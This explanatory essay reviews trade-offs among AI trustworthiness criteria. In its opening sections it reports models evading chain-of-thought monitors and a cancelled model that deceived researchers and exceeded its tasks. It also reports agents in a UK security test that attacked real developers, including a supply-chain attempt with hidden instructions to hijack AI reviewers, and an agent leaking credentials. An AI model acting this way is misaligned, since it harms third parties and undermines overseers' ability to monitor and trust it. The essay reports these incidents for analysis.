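OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. The model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. These results support the view that capability and alignment improve together, but OpenAI also found that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The model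 had more control over what it wrote there, and under adversarial conditions it could sometimes evade monitors designed to catch misbehaviour.

OpenAI's next model was less trustworthy in internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra should have been a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help, but it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

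The cancelled release also affects how to interpret trends across models. Suppose each new model is equally likely to behave better or worse than the last released one, and its developer releases only those that behave better. Each released model would then behave better than the last, even if capability had no effect on behaviour. Ren and colleagues tested released models, as did Rabanser and colleagues, so their results reflect release decisions as well as the effects of capability. If a developer keeps to safety standards, its released models may well become more trustworthy, but part of the improvement will come from the standards.

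### Agents that went beyond a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could hack into computer systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. The agents then took unapproved action against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, counts 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

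In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its contribution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the contribution contained hidden instructions meant to hijack other AI assistants that might review it. In another run, an agent published its own login details so that other agents taking the same test could use them.

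A weaker agent would have lacked the skill to attempt these actions, but they could still have come from an honest mistake. The agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI's technical paper says it is uncertain how far the model understood that it was acting against real people.

A test of ethical knowledge like ETHICS may not reveal this kind of failure. An agent could recognise that attacking strangers is wrong and still attack people it mistakes for part of an exercise. The incidents don't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because the agents were working on hacking challenges with some safety filters disabled.

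### Do the criteria improve together?

Greater capability could still make models more trustworthy indirectly if improving a model in one respect usually improved it in others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford project that tested this on more than 500 image models. The tasks were to recognise animals, cancer in medical images and land use in satellite pictures. The researchers measured five things: accuracy on familiar images, accuracy on slightly changed images, detection of unfamiliar images, calibration, and resistance to attack. Almost every change they made to the training improved only one of the five.

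The main exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of images and then from examples of its task. This improved the reliability measures together and raised a combined score by more than 10%, although accuracy on familiar images fell slightly. Learning from broad data may therefore improve a model more fundamentally than adjusting it for one measure. Developers already pre-train today's language models on a huge scale, but the results on agents show that consistency can still be low.

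*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four types of model on eight data sets covering topics such as mortgages, poverty and heart disease. No type was best on every measure. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate on seven data sets and among the most resistant to attack, but explanations of its predictions often matched its behaviour poorly. Logistic regression had the most faithful explanations but resisted attacks less well.

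On the mortgage data, logistic regression approved Black applicants at a quarter of the rate for white applicants, and gradient boosting at 95%, so the simpler and more readable model was much less fair. When Singh and colleagues adjusted the training data to reduce such differences, accuracy usually fell only a little, but resistance to attack sometimes fell sharply. The size of that fall is uncertain because they measured resistance on only 20 records per run.

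### How protecting privacy can harm fairness

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews how improving a model on one criterion can make it worse on another. It covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimates, and finds that in every pair, improving either one can harm the other. Checking a model for racial bias, for example, usually requires collecting data on people's race. In one set of experiments, all six defences against manipulated inputs made it easier for an attacker to work out whose data the model had learned from.

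Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. During training, each example pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on that example. The method caps the strength of each pull and adds random noise. Examples that the model gets badly wrong pull hardest, and these often come from small groups.

Suppose 90 training examples from a large group each have an influence of 0.5 on the model, and 10 from a small group each have an influence of 4. The small group supplies 40 of the total 85, or 47%. If the developer caps each example's influence at 1, the small group's share falls to 10 of 55, or 18%. The cap reduces only the small group's influence, so the model learns less about the people it already served worst.

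Cresswell uses an invented bank to show how an organisation can improve one aspect of trustworthiness without noticing that another has worsened. Separate teams check a credit-card model for fairness, robustness, explainability and privacy. The privacy team asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with differential privacy, but nobody repeats the fairness check. Months later, the bank discovers that the model is refusing credit to women with sound finances. The teams had each done their checks, but on different versions of the model. Cresswell recommends retesting all the criteria after each change and deciding in advance which matter most.

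Cresswell set out to collect harmful interactions and acknowledges that helpful ones exist, so his review doesn't show which are more common. Most of his examples also concern particular techniques, and a better technique may avoid the damage. He considers the objection that these methods tend to reduce accuracy, and that an inaccurate model is useless however fair or private it is. He answers that an accurate model is also useless if the law doesn't allow anyone to deploy it.

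### Can causal knowledge reduce the conflicts?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general explanation of these conflicts. They treat each criterion as a requirement that one thing stay the same when another changes. Fairness requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when a person's group changes, privacy when one person's data leaves the training set, and robustness when the model moves to a new setting. An explanation of a prediction should show that the prediction responds to relevant changes and not to irrelevant ones. Maximising accuracy rewards a model for responding to anything that helps it predict. Conflicts arise when developers suppress a whole statistical connection even though only part of it is objectionable.

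They propose using causal models, which describe what influences what. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate medical reason to predict a higher risk. Age is also connected with the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. Hospitals differ in policies that affect patients and in how their equipment records data. A developer who knows this can keep the laboratory results, discard the insurance type and ignore the differences in equipment.

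Binkyte and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients. A standard fairness method made predictions less dependent on age, but it couldn't distinguish laboratory results from insurance type and weakened the influence of both. Accuracy fell substantially, with no gain in robustness. Adding noise to every feature for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from other information. The model that used the causal diagram did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method, which needed only part of the causal knowledge but trained on data from several hospitals, came second on these criteria. It did better than the full causal model at a hospital whose data neither had been trained on.

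Much of the causal model's success follows from how the researchers measured it. They scored fairness by how little its predictions depended on insurance type, and explainability by how much its predictions depended on medically justified features. A model that drops insurance type and keeps the justified features will do well on both. The researchers also created the simulated world, so they knew that their diagram was right. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and leave the question of how general the results are to later work.

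On real data, the causal diagram may be wrong, and a model built on it could suppress the wrong connections. Developers usually can't work out what causes what from hospital records alone, so they need experiments, data from varied settings or expert knowledge. Nobody can draw a complete diagram for a large language model, so Binkyte and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as training on pairs of texts that differ only in whether a person is "he" or "she". They also accept that some conflicts will remain. For example, a causal diagram can show that age affects risk through laboratory results, but people may still disagree about whether a hospital should treat older patients differently for that reason.
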